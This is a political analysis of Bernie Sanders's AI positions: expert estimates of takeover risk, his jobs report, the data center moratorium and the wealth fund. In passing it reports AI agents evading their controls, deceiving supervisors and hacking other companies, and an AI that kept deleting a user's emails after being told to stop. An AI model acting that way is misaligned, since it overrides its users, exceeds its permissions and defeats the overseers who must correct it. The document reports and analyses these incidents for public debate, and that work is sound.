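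Christiano is a better insider source than most of these because he now sits on OpenAI's board. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano also wants the companies to stop some of their work on algorithms "right now". In Toronto he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His estimate is as much a personal judgment as Hinton's, but his timetable is much shorter.

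### The event with Chinese scientists

In late April 2026, Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol with Tegmark, Krueger and two scholars who joined from Beijing. Xue Lan, of Tsinghua University, studies science and technology policy and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng Yi heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and belongs to the same committee. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has a transcript.

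Sanders opened by citing more people than he had before, including Bengio, who says that people are "playing with fire", and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, who expects sufficiently intelligent models to deceive people. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had said that companies were serious about building machines that outperform humans at everything, and that the companies did not know whether they could control them. Sanders also cited a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement is the clearest evidence that company leaders took the danger seriously before Sanders did, although it does not mention a pause or a ban.

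He then asked whether Hinton was exaggerating. Tegmark said that Hinton was "sugarcoating it", and Krueger put the risk above 50 percent if nobody acts. Krueger also said that most AI experts in surveys see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad. But in a well-known 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave such an answer, depending on the question.

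Krueger gave the fullest explanation of why control might fail. He said companies are designing agents to work for long periods without supervision, so it is essential to give them the right goals, but researchers do not know how to do that reliably or how to check whether they have succeeded. He had recently asked specialists at a workshop whether any of them thought this problem was solved, and nobody raised a hand. As a small example of lost control, he described a researcher at Meta who asked an AI to tidy an inbox. It began deleting all the emails and continued while the researcher repeatedly told it to stop.

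Zeng agreed that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe. He also worried that people credit current AI with understanding and emotions it does not have, and he blamed the companies for encouraging this. Sanders asked for the "bottom line" and suggested that AI could escape control with calamitous results. Zeng accepted this summary, though it left out his point about exaggerated claims.

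Later, Zeng openly disagreed with Krueger about the future. He described AI as a mirror because it learns bad behavior from human data, and thought a superintelligence could turn out "super altruistic" if people became kinder and designed it differently. He also suggested that perfectly safe AI may be mathematically impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. That argument is shaky because their theorems show that no single method can settle every question of certain kinds, which does not rule out proving a particular system safe.

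Xue spoke mainly about governments. He called international efforts fragmented and said that rivalry between countries, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks held them back. He rejected the idea of a race between the United States and China and proposed that they work together on safety standards.

Fox News, the Washington Post's editorial page and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked the event. They objected to cooperating with China on AI rules, and mostly did not address the scientists' account of the danger. Their suspicion has some basis, since both guests advise the Chinese government. The discussion showed that prominent Chinese experts share the fear, which makes an agreement more plausible, though it doesn't establish that Beijing would sign one or keep to it.

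### How much the testimony proves

Sanders told Gizmodo in July 2025 that the experts he consulted were "all different", but his later events did not reflect this. All four panelists in April had organized or supported public statements about the dangers of advanced AI, and none of the three speakers named for the September briefing was a skeptic.

Yann LeCun would have been an obvious dissenter for Sanders to cite. He shares the "godfather" label with Hinton and was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025. Thompson interviewed him in July 2025, the day before interviewing Hinton, and summarized his case. LeCun thought that current AI could not become powerful enough to be a serious threat, because it learns mostly from text, cannot plan and has no internal model of the world. He also thought that AI would have bad intentions only if people designed them into it. Hinton replied that AI was improving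 in all those respects, and that harmful aims could develop from sub-goals without anyone designing them.

Events have favored Hinton so far. The OpenAI agents organized themselves on a large scale a year later, and nobody had designed them to deceive their supervisors. LeCun could still be right that such systems will fall short of taking over, but Sanders's argument does not require a consensus. A senator who thought Hinton and LeCun equally likely to be right, and who took LeCun's estimate to be zero, would still put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, far more than governments accept from aircraft or medicines.

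The company leaders' warnings pose a different problem, because saying that a product could overpower humanity also advertises its power. Sanders says these men care about wealth and power, not working people, so he needs a reason to believe them on this subject. The usual reply is that people rarely admit to danger in their own products unless it is real. A drug company, for example, would expect to lose customers if it warned of deadly side effects.

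Such warnings may not hurt AI companies. Kennedy notes that investors rushed to buy Anthropic's shares in November 2026 despite Amodei's warnings, although the company had yet to make a net profit. A company can also lose little by backing a slowdown if every competitor has to slow down too. OpenAI and SpaceX supported Anthropic's call for one in September, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders introduced his ban.

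The reply works much better for some statements than for others. OpenAI had little to gain from disclosing that its agents had evaded its controls and attacked another company. Employees who sign warnings risk their careers, and Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely. Amodei's talk of "almost unimaginable power" is less convincing because it would suit a sales pitch just as well. Hinton also distinguishes between the companies. He told CNN that Anthropic was probably the most concerned with safety, that OpenAI had moved toward profit, and that Meta had always cared more about profit.

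Even people who credibly warn of the danger may disagree with Sanders about what to do. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test AI models. In September he said that regulation should act like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that its purpose was "not to stop people developing things". By November he was arguing for slowing everything down, which is close to the pause Sanders wants but well short of a permanent ban.

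## How the fear of losing control fits with the economic critique

Sanders began almost everything he said about AI in 2025 with its economic effects. He argued that as long as a few billionaires own and develop AI, it will move wealth and power from workers to its owners. He told Gizmodo that the technology is "neither good nor bad" in itself. But he said companies had kept almost all the gains from rising productivity for 50 years while real wages fell, and he expected them to keep the gains from AI too unless politics changed. He also thought employers would threaten to replace workers with robots if they didn't accept lower pay.

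Sanders's main remedy is a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. If output per hour rises by 25 percent, a worker produces as much in 32 hours as they used to in 40, so they can take an extra day off without reducing the employer's output. Without such a rule, the employer can dismiss a fifth of the staff and keep the savings.

The longest version of the critique is *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, which Sanders's staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee published in October 2025. They calculate that since 1973 productivity has risen by 150 percent and corporate profits by more than 370 percent, while the average worker's real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets output per hour against pay per week, even though the average working week has become shorter, and it leaves out benefits such as health insurance.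 Correcting for both would narrow the gap but not close it.

The staff blame automation for part of the gap. They cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that from 1987 to 2016 automation removed jobs faster than new ones appeared. The staff expect AI to reshape the economy in less than a decade, whereas the industrial revolution took more than a century. Besides the shorter week, they propose a tax on robots and want large companies to give workers at least 20 percent of their stock and let them elect 45 percent of the board.

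Sanders's objection is about work itself as well as income. In a Fox News article quoted by Fortune (2025), he called work "an integral part of being human". This helps explain why he prefers a shorter work week for everyone to a future in which most people live on government payments.

### The estimate of 97 million lost jobs

The staff report is best known for its forecast that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff started from O*NET, a federal database that breaks occupations down into tasks. They gave 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations to GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, and asked how far machines could automate each task within ten years. The model could answer not at all, with a human involved, partly, or fully. The staff then took four steps:

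1. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones.
2. They converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced.
3. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people who held the job in 2023.
4. They added up the results for all the occupations.

The total was 97 million, including 89 percent of fast food and counter workers, 64 percent of accountants and 47 percent of truck drivers.

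The weakest part of the estimate is the conversion from tasks to workers, which the staff's account of their method does not explain. They predict, for example, that 40 percent of registered nurses' jobs will disappear. The estimate assumes that if machines could do 40 percent of a nurse's work, a hospital would dismiss 40 percent of its nurses. The hospital might instead keep them all and give patients more attention, or decide that the machines cost too much.

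In *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Rinehart (2025) objects that the report's model takes little account of what firms gain or lose by adopting AI, or of how they reassign tasks. He also notes that a small change of method once lowered a similar forecast from 47 percent of jobs to 9 percent.

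Rinehart's other statistical objection is less convincing because it compares permanent losses with ordinary turnover, in which most people who leave a job find another. He writes that the economy loses 4 to 6 million jobs in an ordinary month, so 100 million over a decade would be at most about a fifth of normal turnover. But the staff are counting work that machines would take over for good, and 100 million jobs would be more than half of the total by his own figure of 170 million workers.

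The staff openly acknowledged the uncertainty, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and calling the result one possible future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. Sanders was less careful in the Guardian, where he wrote that the report "found" that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs and did not mention that the ratings came from a chatbot maker's own model. AI has improved quickly since then, which makes the ratings of what machines can do more plausible, but the method of converting those ratings into lost jobs is still flawed.

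### What the company leaders predicted

Sanders relies at least as much on the predictions of executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expected half of all white-collar jobs in the country to disappear within a decade. Bill Gates said people "won't be needed for most things", and Elon Musk said that AI and robots would replace all jobs and make work optional. In the draft of his March 2026 bill, Sanders also cited Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who predicted that AI would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

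At Georgetown, Hinton said AI companies were "betting on AI replacing people" to recover the roughly trillion dollars they were investing. An executive who predicts mass unemployment is therefore also telling investors how large the market will be, and so has an interest in making the prediction.

A machine that could do every job would have to match people at almost every intellectual task, which is AGI. Anyone who takes Musk's forecast seriously therefore already accepts most of the first step in the argument about superintelligence, though Sanders did not draw this conclusion in 2025.

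The staff report came even closer to that argument. In a table of layoffs and executive pay, the Senate HELP Committee staff quoted Meta as saying that its AI systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". They also warned that software engineers were creating their replacements, which could then create replacements of their own. The staff presented this as evidence about jobs in October 2025, and eleven months later Sanders wanted to make it a crime to build a system that could automate AI research.

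### Two meanings of control

Sanders told Gizmodo that who benefits from AI was "the most important issue". He put loss of control last in his Guardian article and on CNN that December. The order by itself is weak evidence of his priorities, since a speaker may save the most dramatic point for the end. In the spring of 2026 he again put extinction last in the Wall Street Journal, after jobs, relationships, privacy, democracy and the environment. By then, however, he called himself deeply concerned about it.

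Sanders said at Georgetown that the struggle over AI is about "who controls it and who benefits from it", The Hoya reported. This assumes that someone can control AI. If Hinton is right that people might be unable to switch off an advanced system, its owners would have no more control over it than anyone else.

Even so, there is a good case that the fear of losing control belongs with the economic critique. A company that replaces workers keeps the savings and leaves others to deal with the unemployment. Similarly, a company that rushes out a dangerous system keeps the profits if all goes well, but everyone shares the harm if it doesn't. In both cases the people making the decision do not bear most of the harm, and a competitor may overtake them if they hesitate. Sanders's answer to both problems is to give the public a say.

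The two concerns are connected by more than a shared motive. AI that can replace an employee has to work for long periods without supervision, which also makes it harder to control. If Hinton is right that the companies expect to make their money by replacing workers, they are under pressure to build more independent machines.

Money also affects whether government can respond to either danger. Sanders said in the Wall Street Journal that the AI industry had spent more than $185 million to keep Congress from acting. Rules to keep AI under human control face the same lobbyists as rules to protect workers.

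But the two fears have different remedies. Fairer ownership would not make a superintelligence controllable. Sanders has compared the possible damage from AI to Chernobyl, where a socialist state owned the reactor. Governments can also race each other to build AI for military or political reasons, even if no billionaires are involved. A perfectly safe AI could still impoverish workers, and might do so faster because employers would rather buy a machine they can trust.

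The two fears also put people on different sides. In the economic critique, the owners gain at the workers' expense. If AI escapes control, the owners lose too, so Sanders can oppose Musk on wages and still quote him on the risk of extinction. Some of Sanders's allies on superintelligence reject his economics altogether. In September 2026 he attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune.

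### Criticism from the left

A 2026 essay in Common Dreams, the progressive news site, praises Sanders for taking on the companies but argues that he ranks the wrong danger first. According to the essay, films have taught people to imagine a superior intelligence as cunning and ruthless, but that picture comes from the men who already run the world. The essay says the catastrophe "requires no science fiction" because a small class of men already owns and commands machine intelligence and uses it for their own ends.

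The essay is right that human owners chose to build these systems and could choose differently. But it opens with AI models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that got loose and hacked other companies, and those models are hard to describe as under their owners' command. It also quotes Sanders's remark that the richest people in the world are building a "runaway train with no brakes" and admit they do not understand it. The essay takes this to show that the train has owners, but they can't stop it if it has no brakes.

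The fear also does not depend on imagining a ruthless AI, since Hinton's argument applies to agents with ordinary goals. The essay expresses hope for a machine with more restraint and generosity than people have, but acknowledges that "Nothing guarantees the machines will have it". The lack of a guarantee is almost all Sanders needs to argue for stopping superintelligence.

### The data center moratorium

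Sanders's proposals show how slowly the two fears came together. He gave his reasons for the December 2025 moratorium proposal in a short video. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders calls for halt on AI data center construction* lists three points: who is pushing AI, what it will do to the working class, and children who get their emotional support from it. A detailed account in Common Dreams lists the same points. WCBM, a Baltimore radio station, quotes the video at length, including his closing statement that the pause will give democracy "a chance to catch up". None of these three accounts mentions AI escaping human control, so he probably left it out.

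By March 2026, Bernie Sanders had added the fear of losing control to his economic critique of AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from his Senate office, presented the bill as a pause to "ensure the safety of humanity". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat who was his partner in the House, spoke of "existential harm" to society, but her examples were government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

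Under the draft, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress passed laws that met three sets of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release to ensure, among other things, that they did not threaten "the future of humanity". Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent it from displacing them. New data centers would have to create union jobs without raising electricity bills or worsening climate change.

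Because the bill required all of these, solving the safety problem without dealing with unemployment, or the reverse, would not have ended the moratorium. That makes sense as a way to build a coalition, since people who cared about only one of the problems had a reason to support the whole bill, but it makes less sense as safety policy. The bill would also have banned exports of AI chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Read literally, it might have barred exports even to a country with excellent safety rules if that country lacked comparable labor rules.

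The bill had a more serious gap on loss of control. Companies could have kept training new models in their existing data centers, and the government would have reviewed only products about to be released. The OpenAI agents that broke into other computers in 2026 did so during the company's own exercise. Sanders closed much of this gap in September with his superintelligence bill, which covered development as well as release.

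### Public ownership of the AI companies

Between those two bills, Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, describes a one-time 50 percent tax that the companies would pay in stock. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a government-owned investment fund, would hold the shares, and seven commissioners would vote them. The president would choose the commissioners from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders argued that AI companies had built their products from humanity's collective knowledge and owed the public a return.

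The office valued the fund at $7 trillion. A 5 percent annual payout would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Munis (2026) notes in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most valuable companies, were not profitable. When reporters asked Sanders about this, he said the public could not lose money because "We're not buying it. We're getting it." His reply addresses the cost to the public but does not explain where the checks would come from. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would presumably have to sell shares, which would reduce its votes.

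Less than three months later, Sanders announced his plan to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. The plan is compatible with his call for the public to own half of AI companies, because he saw the shares partly as a way to restrain them. An owner can consistently want a company to make money from safe products and to stop making dangerous ones. Even before he introduced the fund bill, Sanders said on CNN's *The Source with Kaitlan Collins* (2026) that half ownership would let the public refuse plans that led to mass unemployment or "maybe even an existential threat to the planet". In the same interview, he called for a moratorium and for international cooperation to prevent a superintelligence from escaping human control.

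The finances are harder to reconcile. The $7 trillion figure came from stock prices that depended on investors' hopes for much more powerful AI. Sanders's office also said that if the companies kept growing as fast as many analysts expected, the fund could help guarantee health care, education and housing. Sanders can support both the fund and a ban on the most advanced systems, but he cannot promise $7 trillion as well, because the ban would probably reduce both the share prices and the payments.

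Voters who receive a yearly check might also turn against the ban. The data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier raise a broader form of this objection in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They share the senator's alarm about concentrated wealth, but they argue that a government that owns stock in AI companies has a reason to loosen regulation and help them grow. They write that Norway's oil-funded wealth fund owns shares in oil companies and that this has not made those companies greener. The comparison is imperfect because Norway's fund usually holds small stakes, while the senator wants enough votes to block decisions. But larger stakes would also give the government more to lose.

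They would rather tax the companies and have governments build competing AI. They point to Apertus, a public Swiss language model that is more transparent than the leading commercial ones but much less capable. Taxes would share the wealth without giving the government a direct stake in share prices, which is an advantage over Sanders's plan. Neither proposal would stop a private company from losing control of a superintelligence, so he would still need a separate law for that.

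Collins also raised the problem that if the bill passed tomorrow, President Trump and a Republican Congress would have the deciding votes. Sanders accepted this as democracy and said that people can influence politicians but not the heads of large corporations. That is a fair defense of public ownership in principle, but it doesn't show that the fund would reduce the danger. A president who opposed regulation could try to fill the commission with people who would never vote to slow AI development.

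### How other Democrats responded

Munis reported in June that no other senator had signed on to the fund bill. Sam Altman had asked to meet Sanders and told him he agreed the public should own part of the AI companies, but not half.

The data center moratorium won much more support. Most Democrats rejected it at first. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a February 2026 statement from his Senate office, Sanders recalled that people had considered it a "radical, fringe and Luddite idea". Denver had just announced its own moratorium when the statement came out. By the fall, New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers, and candidates from both parties were supporting pauses in their states. Local anger about electricity bills and land probably won the idea more support than fear of superintelligence did. In a Fox News poll, 70 percent of voters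 opposed an AI data center in their community.

Few Democrats went as far as Sanders. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported his call for companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None did, though almost none criticized him, and about half did not reply. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her work on the data center bill and declined to comment on halting the technology. Ro Khanna supported a pause on data centers in three states, a change from his earlier position, but did not directly address Sanders's proposal. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, said a pause was fine, "but then what?" He wanted to use the time to plan for the country's energy needs and make the technology companies pay for upgrades to the power system.
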